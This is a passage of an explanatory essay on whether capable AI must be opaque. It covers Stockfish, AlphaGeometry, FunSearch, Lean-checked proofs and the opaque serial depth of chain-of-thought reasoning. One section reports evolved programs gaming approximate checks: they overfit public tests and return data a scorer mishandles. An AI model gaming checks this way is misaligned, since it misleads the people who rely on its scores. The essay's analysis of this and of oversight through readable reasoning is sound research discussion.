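The engine still uses human chess knowledge, however. Stockfish 18 added network inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Each release gained up to about 45 points over the one before, though other changes contributed. As with the columns of a medical table, people choose some of the concepts, and the network learns to combine them in a way that nobody can read.

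A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* objected to the removal because the old rules had about a dozen factors that matched the way people think and that users could switch on and off. They considered the old evaluation weaker than the network but still better than any human. For a player who wants to understand a position, an engine that is 250 points weaker but shows which factors produced its evaluation might be the better tool. The project's tests measure only playing strength, so they don't capture this benefit.

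### How far the comparison reaches

The Stockfish tests are strong evidence for the second step of the argument for opacity, that people cannot write the best heuristics by hand. Experts spent years refining their rules, with an objective measure of success and an enormous number of test games, but a network running on the same processors clearly beat those rules.

The tests are much weaker evidence that the best heuristics must be unreadable, because they replaced a readable, hand-written evaluation with one that was both unreadable and trained. To separate the effects of these two changes, someone would have to train a readable evaluation on the same positions. It could be a sum of curves and pair terms, like the additive models that do well on tabular data, with a program choosing the terms. None of the Stockfish tests described here included such an evaluation.

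The widening of the gap from 93 to 250 points is also hard to interpret, because the developers froze the old evaluation in 2020 and kept improving the network. For Stockfish 14, they trained it on billions of positions, many of them scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. For Stockfish 19, the training data grew to hundreds of billions of positions. Nobody made a comparable effort to tune the readable rules on this data.

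A trained readable evaluation might still lose. If good chess judgement has a heavy tail of exceptions, as Lillicrap and Kording argue for Go, the evaluation would need a huge number of terms, making it tedious to read and slow to compute. With equal computing time, the engine would then search fewer positions, which would weaken its play. The 2020 tests did not test this prediction.

### Playing without search

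Stockfish's network replaces only the evaluation and leaves the search explicit. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could replace the search as well. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the scores. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

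The network can't simply have memorised the answers. Its training data contained about 57 scores for each of its weights, and most positions in a new game never occurred in that data. It found the entire solution to 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.3% of which began from a position in the training data. Results of search can therefore be stored in weights in a form that works for new positions.

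The transformer is still weaker than the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate. In a tournament between engines, the transformer was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711, which gives the transformer an expected score of about 9% in a game between them. Increasing the transformer's size from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 rating points, but doubling it from there added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether a still larger network would close the gap.

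The same tournament included two engines that learned by playing against themselves, each with and without search. Without search, they picked the move that led to the position their network rated best.

| Engine | Rating without search | Rating with search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 | 440 |

Search, an explicit method that fits on a page, thus still adds more than 400 rating points to strong learned judgement. The versions were not compared at equal computing time, since those with search examined hundreds of positions per move.

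The transformer's best-known result is a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that a program would play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The transformer also had a little help from search. It tended to switch between winning plans in overwhelmingly won positions, so the researchers had Stockfish confirm the win and choose among the transformer's top five moves.

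At equal computing time, the transformer would do badly. Ruoss and colleagues call it too slow for engine tournaments. Each run takes roughly 21 billion multiplications, because the model reads 79 tokens and uses nearly all of its 270 million weights for each one. Choosing among 30 legal moves takes one run per move, or over 600 billion multiplications. Stockfish's original network needs only thousands of operations per position, so it could evaluate millions of positions with the same amount of arithmetic. Under a time limit, the winning design keeps the search explicit and the opaque part small.

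Putting everything into one network probably also makes the program harder to interpret. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in the transformer's internal activity. Their detectors were up to 85% accurate in early layers, but only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15, and guessing would be 50% accurate. They conclude that the network drifts towards "alien" representations as it gets closer to choosing a move. A less dramatic explanation is that the later layers only have to predict a score. Once the network has taken control of the centre into account, it no longer needs to keep that concept in a form that a simple detector can find.

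### Exact tables that teach no rule

Endgame tables are at the opposite extreme. They involve no learning and no approximation, and they list the correct result of every position with a small number of pieces. A short program can produce them by working backwards:

1. It marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
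3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and marks the remaining positions as draws.

The widely used Syzygy tables take up about 150 gigabytes for positions with up to six pieces, including kings, and more than 16 terabytes for seven. Each extra piece makes the tables roughly a hundred times larger, so this method will never reach the 32 pieces of the starting position.

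Anyone can look up a position in the endgame tables, see who wins, and check the result by following the winning moves to checkmate. Yet the tables contain no rule that people can use to play these endings. Some seven-piece positions take more than 500 moves to win against the best defence, with no explanation of what the moves in the middle achieve. A strong player can have a complete and exact answer, computed by a program that fits on a page, and still gain no understanding to apply to the next position. This opacity isn't caused by machine learning, which the program doesn't use, or by a shortage of compute, since the tables have already been computed.

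The tables also show that a good heuristic can make much exact knowledge unnecessary. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, the engine considers only moves that preserve the best result when a position is in the tables, and it can also consult them while searching from earlier positions. In the measurements in Stockfish's *Useful data*, six-piece tables added about 15 points for Stockfish 6 to 8, which used hand-written rules, but only 2.7 points for Stockfish 15, which had a network. The later engine had also improved in other ways, but the developers say the arrival of the network is clearly visible in the results. The network file, a few tens of megabytes, apparently provides most of the practical benefit of 150 gigabytes of exact answers.

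### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can extract some of a network's knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had not been trained on any human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

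They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, much like the arrows that represent concepts in superposition. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. For each such position, Schut and colleagues looked for a direction *v* with as few nonzero entries as possible that satisfies

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and *z*⁻ its activity along a worse one. A direction that meets this condition may stand for something that AlphaZero was trying to achieve. For some concepts they reversed the inequality, because a plan can also aim to avoid something.

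To find the useful directions, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, the student, on example positions for one concept at a time. They kept concepts that helped the student find the right move in new examples. They also required that the student had not already learned the concept, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test, which compared AlphaZero's games with human ones, removed 27% of the rest.

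Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts without help. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
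|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking a pawn move by Black, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which by the usual count is nine points of material for six. The pawn move had weakened Black's king enough to justify the sacrifice. Without it, White would have been losing.

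The experiment was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, so the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players of this class, who already search for unusual ideas. Their experiment with a weaker version of AlphaZero did include such a comparison. The weaker version improved considerably more when trained on examples of a concept than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the concepts contain something specific that can be taught, at least to a machine.

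If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, people can grasp some of what a network discovered for itself, which counts against the idea that superhuman skill must consist entirely of things they can't. But these were the best players in the world, and the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable. The players also learned from examples and came away without a rule they could write down. Schut and colleagues describe the concepts but warn that the descriptions may miss much of their depth, and they concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. To describe the concepts better, they mapped how the new concepts relate to ones that already have names. The concept behind the queen sacrifice was related to White's control of space, which hints at the plan but is far too vague to add to a hand-written evaluation.

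## Systems that hand work to explicit programs

In Stockfish, an explicit search looks ahead and a small network only scores the positions. Similarly, in many other systems a learned model proposes something and an explicit program calculates, searches or checks. Tool offloading means passing part of a model's task to a tool such as a calculator, an equation solver or a proof checker. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols, rules or programs. If explicit programs can take over most of a task, limited compute can require opacity only in the rest, so the size and content of that remainder matter.

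### One multiplication, done two ways

Suppose someone asks a language model how much a factory earned by selling 4,738 machines at $6,259 each. The answer is $29,655,142. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds the 16 products in columns. The thousands column alone holds four products, 48 + 6 + 35 + 36, plus a carry of 10 from the hundreds column.

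A model that answers at once has nowhere to write these columns, so the whole calculation takes place in the network's activity. It also writes its answer from left to right, so it has to write the leading 29 before any of the digits whose carries affect it. If the model multiplies with a collection of narrow rules, like the one Nikankin and colleagues found for simpler arithmetic, a person can't follow how the rules together produce 29,655,142.

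The model can instead write a one-line program, `print(4738 * 6259)`, which an ordinary Python interpreter runs. The model then copies the output into its reply.

| Step | Model answers directly | Model writes code |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the question calls for this multiplication | Nobody can follow it | Nobody can follow it, but the code shows what the model decided |
| Multiplying | Nobody can follow it | Anyone can follow it and repeat it on paper |
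| Stating the result | A person can check it only by multiplying again | A person can compare it with the program's output |

If the question had also mentioned 38 returned machines, a reader could see from the code whether the model had subtracted them, but not why it did or didn't.

Readability takes almost no extra compute here. The program is about as long as the answer, and the processor's multiplication is negligible compared with the billions a large model performs for every token. A few lines of code would still be enough for a million rows of sales, whereas a model working alone would have to process every row. The interpretability tax for this part of the task is below 1.

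*PAL* (2022) introduced this approach for word problems. The model writes its solution as a mixture of plain-English comments and Python code, and the interpreter produces the answer. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, names PAL and Program of Thoughts, a similar method from 2023, as the two representative examples. Current coding agents also read the program's output and revise the program, often over many rounds.

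### Thirty olympiad problems

How much a tool adds depends on how much of the task it can take over, and this can be measured unusually cleanly in geometry. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

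The explicit part of AlphaGeometry is a deduction engine, and a person can follow its every step. It starts from the facts in the problem and applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one" until nothing new follows. It also turns statements about angles, lengths and ratios into linear equations. Given *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, for example, it deduces that *b* and *d* are equal, since both lie halfway between *a* and *c*.

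The engine reasons only about points already in the figure, but many proofs need an extra one. For example, to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, one can add the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match. There are infinitely many points to choose from, so the engine needs a heuristic. In AlphaGeometry, a language model with 151 million weights picks a point to add, and the engine then deduces everything it can. These steps repeat until the engine finds a proof or time runs out.

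The model learned from 100 million theorems that the engine had derived from random figures. Whenever a proof used a point that the theorem's statement didn't require, that point became an example of a useful addition.

Trinh and colleagues tested the same engine with different sources of extra points. The engine solved 14 problems alone, 15 with suggestions from GPT-4, a general language model released in 2023, 18 with heuristics written by people, and 25 with the trained model. GPT-4 solved none when it had to write whole proofs, so using the engine raised its score from 0 to 15, but the engine accounted for nearly all of that. The heuristics had about as much computing time as the trained model, so this comparison, like the Stockfish tests, was good evidence that learned shortcuts beat hand-written ones.

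Two later studies did much better without any learning. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested an algebraic procedure that Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. It translates a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks mechanically whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had credited it with solving ten problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, including two that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, and all but one of the 15 took less than five seconds. They solved 21 when they ran it alongside AlphaGeometry's engine. However, people can't read the proofs that Wu's method produces, so its answers explain little even though the procedure is explicit, as with endgame tables.

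Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, then solved 28 of the 30 with HAGeo, which contains no neural network. HAGeo gives the figure numerical coordinates, calculates candidate points such as midpoints, reflections and intersections, and looks for those that also lie on another line or circle. For example, the midpoint between a corner of a triangle and the point where its three altitudes meet always lies on the circle through the midpoints of the sides. The heuristic applies Gowers's principle that if a point lies on a circle for no obvious reason, there is probably a reason, and it may help the proof. HAGeo picks a few such points at random, adds some arbitrary ones and runs its engine, making up to 4,096 attempts per problem.

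| Source of extra points | Solved | Computing available |
|---|---|---|
| None, AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | Seconds to minutes per problem |
| Hand-written heuristics, same engine | 18 | 250 processors for 1.5 hours per problem |
| None, same engine plus Wu's method | 21 | A laptop, 5 minutes per problem |
| Trained model, same engine | 25 | 4 graphics chips per problem, plus 10,000 processors shared by all 30 |
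| Random points, HAGeo's engine | 25 | 64 processor cores for 1.5 hours in total |
| HAGeo's heuristics and engine | 28 | 64 processor cores for 1.5 hours in total |

Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which lowers its score to 24.

HAGeo was limited to 96 core-hours for the whole problem set, while the hand-written heuristics of 2024 could use 375 processor-hours on a single problem. Generating AlphaGeometry's training data also took 7.2 million processor-hours, before training began. On this benchmark, the readable system performed better and used far less computation.

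The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heuristics, though, because HAGeo's engine is also about 24 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can test many more points. Without extra points, HAGeo's engine solves 15 problems, hardly more than AlphaGeometry's, but with random points it solves 25. Most of the improvement therefore comes from trying many points quickly, and the heuristics add three more problems. They add more on a larger set of 409 problems, where HAGeo solved 263 with its heuristics and 204 with random points, using the same engine and the same number of tries. AlphaGeometry solved 177, but Duan and colleagues had to cut its search drastically to fit their machine, so that figure understates its ability.

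A fairer test would give a learned model a fast engine too. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) comes close to this by combining several stronger language models with a better engine. AlphaGeometry2 solves all 30 problems, so the learned approach leads again by two, but that margin doesn't mean much on such a small set.

### When readable heuristics catch up

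HAGeo appeared almost two years after AlphaGeometry. If that pattern were common, the interpretability tax would often be a delay between an opaque system achieving a result and people finding a readable way to match it. The learned model's early lead would then reflect the weakness of its rivals in 2024, not knowledge that is hard to write down. The hand-written heuristics it beat were fixed templates, and nobody had spent years testing them the way Stockfish's volunteers had tested their evaluation.

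HAGeo, the later and readable system, also benefited from AlphaGeometry. Its engine follows the design that Trinh and colleagues introduced, and its developers knew from AlphaGeometry that such an engine could solve many problems if given the right auxiliary points. People are more willing to look for a better solution when they know one exists. It is hard to say whether anyone would have built HAGeo without that example.

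While readable heuristics caught up on a narrow, fixed set of problems, opaque learned systems moved on to a broader one. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the first competitive olympiad systems depended heavily on symbolic tools. At the 2025 olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level by writing entire proofs in ordinary language. That contest includes algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and HAGeo's language can't express most of those problems.

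### Searches that produce programs

A learned model can also look for the heuristic itself and write it down as code. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, did this with FunSearch:

1. A person writes a program that scores solutions, and a skeleton program with one function missing.
2. A language model reads two earlier versions of the function and writes a new one.
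3. The scoring program runs the new version, and a database stores it with its score if it works.
4. The process repeats about a million times, and the best and shortest versions are the likeliest to serve as examples.

The finished program runs without the language model, so people need to understand only the program. In one case, FunSearch looked for large collections of number sequences that satisfy a certain rule, and its winning program improved a long-studied bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. By reading this program, mathematicians noticed that it divided the 12 positions in each sequence into four groups of three. Rotating the three entries within any group, in every sequence at once, left the collection as a whole unchanged. The mathematicians then restricted FunSearch to collections with this kind of symmetry, which made the search much smaller and let it handle longer sequences. The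 restricted search raised the bound to 2.2202. The final collection has 237,984 members, and a few lines of code generate it.

FunSearch's programs for packing are a harder case. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. The usual rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. In a test with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's program used only 0.03% more. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that such programs tend to be interpretable.

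Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tested that claim by trying to understand two of them. The first is a list of 11 conditions for bins of size 150 and items of sizes 20 to 100. It amounts to a simple policy that puts each item where it leaves a gap of at most 7 or, failing that, more than 21, and opens a new bin if neither is possible. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15 could never be filled. A gap of 5 wastes little, and a gap of 40 can still take another item.

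The second program, for a different mix of sizes, gives each bin a score based on

(*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³,

where *b* is the bin's free space, *c* the largest free space and *s* the item's size. It then reverses the sign for every bin that the item wouldn't fill exactly, and subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Every operation is visible, but Herrmann and Pallez, who are experts on such problems, couldn't tell from the code why it worked. They had to run it and record its choices, as they would have done with a black box. It turned out to follow roughly the same policy as the first program, with a threshold of about 20 that appears nowhere in the code.

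Herrmann and Pallez then wrote the policy as a rule with two adjustable thresholds. It used 0.71% fewer bins than the first program and 0.12% fewer than the second, and tuning it took minutes on a laptop. Again, a simple, readable heuristic outperformed what an opaque search had produced. They concede that knowing best fit could be beaten may have helped them.

Code can therefore be only checkable, meaning that anyone can run it and measure how well it does, but nobody can say why it works. More work sometimes makes it readable. The mathematician Williamson used AlphaEvolve, a successor of FunSearch, to look for large, high-dimensional cubes inside a network that links all the possible orderings of *n* objects. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) recalls that it took one night to find a program that seemed to work for every *n*. He and his colleagues then spent several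 days "decompiling" the program into a construction that people could understand, which they could prove to be within a constant factor of the best possible.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, offer a reason why evolved code can be hard to read. They recorded 121 searches by four systems of this type. The systems most often adjusted numerical constants, and about 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. In the mathematical tasks, the typical best program ended with 1.7 times as many numbers as it started with, although it was only 1.33 times as long. Constants that nobody chose for a reason are hard to interpret, as a network's weights are, though a program has far fewer of them.

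Researchers can counter this by giving up a little performance. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play a simple strategic game. It based its explanations on the simplest programs that fit the data well, not the ones that fit best.

### Control policies written as code

A policy is a rule for choosing what a robot, a game player or a scheduler does in each situation. Most learned policies are neural networks, but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several methods that produce programs instead. In 2018, Verma and colleagues restricted the policy to programs written in a small language designed for the task. A later method alternates between improving a network by ordinary training and finding the program that most closely matches it. Developers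 can also use a network by default and switch to a program whenever the network's chosen action might be unsafe.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives an example from factory scheduling. One learned rule chooses the job with the most work remaining if

1.00 + 1.20 × AO − 1.84 × ST + (three similar terms) > 0.

AO measures how many operations are available, and ST measures how much their durations vary. Suppose AO is 0.5 and the three other terms cancel out. If ST is 0.2, the total is 1.23 and the scheduler applies the rule. If ST is 0.9, the total is −0.06 and the scheduler moves on to another rule. A supervisor can trace that decision and see some sense in it, since starting the longest jobs first can hold up everything else when durations vary widely. But the supervisor can't tell from the program why the weight on ST is 1.84 rather than 1.5.

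Researchers have often reported that programs cope better than networks with situations unlike those in training. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examined such comparisons and found that networks could do as well as programs after simple changes to their inputs and training. It argues that the tests were too easy to show what programs are good at. The evidence so far does not show that either programs or networks perform better in general.

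It is also partly an assumption that these programs are readable. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) converted trees and small networks into Python and found that trees looked more readable when measured by running time, but networks could look more readable when measured by size. *DiPRL* (2026) presents a method for learning such programs but leaves it to future work to verify that they are easier to understand.

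### Answers that come with a certificate

For some tasks, people can check a system's answer without understanding how the system found it. If a machine reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication, even if the machine guessed. Answers that people can check this way are called certificates.

A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of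 about 17 million lines of Lean and had no accompanying paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. Its checks matched four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted shortly before: whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Answering these questions doesn't require understanding the argument. Reading the proof at one line per second would take more than six months without a break, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

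Both the proof and the search that found it are thus hard to read in this case, but one can be hard to read without the other. In the same week, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one may have to walk along to get from one corner of a many-dimensional solid to another. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the company published an ordinary paper along with Lean proofs, but did not disclose the computing time, the model's instructions or the extent of human guidance. Specialists can therefore study the argument, although they know almost nothing about how the model arrived at it.

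Mathematicians had proofs without understanding long before language models. Williamson mentions two that didn't involve neural networks: the proof of the four colour theorem in the 1970s, for which a computer checked thousands of cases, and a more recent proof about Pythagorean triples that takes up 200 terabytes.

A certificate covers only the exact statement that the checker received. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the proof checker Lean had accepted a proof of one counterexample. One counterexample disproves the conjecture, but the papers also state that there are infinitely many, and the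 certificate doesn't cover that claim.

Certificates work in mathematics because people can state exactly what they want, checking takes far less effort than searching, and any answer that passes the check is correct. Few other tasks meet all these conditions. A chess program can certify a forced checkmate in three moves by listing the replies, but no short certificate is known for the best opening move. Nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian to check a photograph against. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only after lending the money.

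Developers often use an approximate check instead, and searches find programs that exploit its flaws. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs for competitive coding problems on tests the search had never seen. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. In one case the public score had risen while the rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, reports that candidate programs sometimes raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the scoring program mishandled. When programs can exploit a check, people have to read the product themselves, which is much easier if it is a short program rather than a network.

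### What to try and how to frame the task

In each of these systems that contains a learned model, the model's choice of what to try remains opaque. AlphaGeometry prints a proof that a pupil can follow, but no one can say why its model suggested one point rather than another. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the work from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might fit together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians can study what follows from the suggestion without learning what in the network produced it. People often can't explain where their own ideas come from either, although they can usually answer questions about them.

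Explicit programs don't take over the framing of the task either. A person or another system has to turn a question into code, a contest problem into the engine's language or a conjecture into Lean. Duan and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o translate geometry problems for their larger benchmark. Fewer than 20% of the problems were translated automatically and passed a numerical check, and people corrected the rest by hand. An engine may give a valid proof of a mistranslated problem, so Buzzard's list starts with whether the formal statement means what people think it means, which a person has to judge by reading it.

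This remaining opacity matters more when a proposal takes effect before it is checked. In geometry, a useless suggestion only wastes a few seconds of the engine's time. A bad function in FunSearch is similarly harmless because the scoring program discards it. But an agent that sends payments or changes a patient's medication acts before anyone can find out whether its choices were good. Explicit tools can make its arithmetic exact and its records easy to read, but a supervisor can't use them to find out why it chose an action.

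## Reasoning written out in text

A supervisor who wants to know why an agent chose an action can often read what it wrote beforehand. Leading language models usually produce a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work through intermediate steps before they answer or act. Developers train models to do this because it makes them better at hard problems, and the readability is a side effect. Limited compute may make a system easier to read here, because current models can carry out only so many consecutive steps inside the network and have to write out the steps of a longer argument.

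### Why long reasoning needs text

A transformer produces each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it calculated for the current token and for earlier ones, but information never moves back down the stack. At the top, the model picks a token, and only that token goes back in at the bottom. In a model with 60 layers, a result can therefore pass through at most 60 layers before the model has to write it out as text to build on it further.

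For example, when a model multiplies 4,738 by 6,259 without writing out intermediate steps, it must handle all the columns and carries in one pass through its layers for each digit of the answer. If it first writes out the 16 single-digit products, it can read them back and add them up in later passes.

The number of consecutive steps matters more than the total amount of work, because a network can do many calculations in parallel. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a machine that adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, finishes in ten rounds. Other calculations are harder to do in parallel, such as repeatedly applying the rule that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Each step needs the previous result, and nobody knows a general shortcut to the end, so making the network wider doesn't help much.

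Computer scientists study this limit with circuits of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the time it needs if all its gates work in parallel. In 2022, William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith showed that shallow circuits can compute anything that a certain idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute without a chain of thought. Depending on the assumptions, the depth of these circuits either stays constant as the input grows or increases only with the logarithm of the input's length.

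Some problems that ordinary computers solve quickly probably have no circuits shallow enough for a transformer to compute in one pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning when actions have partly random results. Writing out tokens removes this restriction, because each token gives the model another pass through its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, if the number of tokens it may write is also polynomial in the input's length.

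These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't show how much reasoning a particular model can do between one word and the next.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring a model's *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation it can do between two points that people can read. For an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens.

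To calculate it, they break the network down into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as addition or multiplication, each of which counts as one step. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because separate pairs can be added at the same time. Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up the results | Apply the unit's function | Steps |
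|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 (only one input) | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 (four inputs) | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 (four inputs) | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The official depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and isn't enormously larger than the network. Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, but any circuit that meets both conditions provides an upper bound. The bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models are as follows, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text.

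| Model | Upper bound | At the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its depth is only 2.6 times as great. Doubling the text length adds just 20 steps to the largest model's bound of 11,662. Most of the 11,662 steps are very small, so they amount to far fewer steps of an argument. The 27B model has 62 layers, each accounting for about 188 steps, and many of those just add numbers in pairs to form a long sum.

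Some ways of saving compute leave opaque depth low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied an automatic version of their method to a mixture-of-experts model that has 91 billion weights but uses 11 billion for each token. They got a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of layers, which is 28 in the mixture-of-experts model and 48 in Gemma. The example still shows that a developer can give a model far more room for knowledge without letting it reason for longer between words.

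Other designs raise the depth a great deal. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the longest unreadable path grows as follows.

| Design | Longest unreadable path grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | number of layers |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from each token to the next | number of layers + number of tokens |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden numbers instead of written tokens | number of layers × number of hidden steps |
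| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts from one query to the next | no limit |

If Gemma 3 27B replaced 10,000 tokens of written reasoning with 10,000 hidden steps, for instance, the bound on its depth would rise from 11,662 to about 117 million. An unreadable memory removes the bound, because the model can take out a stored result, work on it and put it back any number of times. A memory of ordinary text would not add to the depth.

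### Someone has to say what counts as readable

These numbers depend on an informal judgement about what people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat tokens as readable and hidden numbers as unreadable, but they admit that no precise definition of readability exists. If people couldn't understand the tokens either, the depth of an ordinary model would also have to include its whole chain of thought. If a tool could reliably translate every hidden step into words, the 117 million would fall back to 11,662.

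Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to make this judgement. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they read at that point. The other is to look at what training rewarded. Training a model to imitate human writing encourages it to use words in their usual sense. Training for right answers rewards text that helps the model reach them, whether or not a person can follow it. They think imitation still has more influence on the chain of thought, but that this could change if developers greatly expand training for right answers.

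The readable points in a model's computation may not explain its answer. A text diffusion model writes a whole passage at once and then revises it over many rounds. If every draft counts as readable, the model's opaque depth is that of a single round, about the same as for an ordinary transformer. But the drafts might show only that the answer changed from 17 to 25, not why. An ordinary model's chain of thought often gives reasons, because it imitates people who explain themselves, but opaque depth doesn't measure whether the readable text gives reasons.

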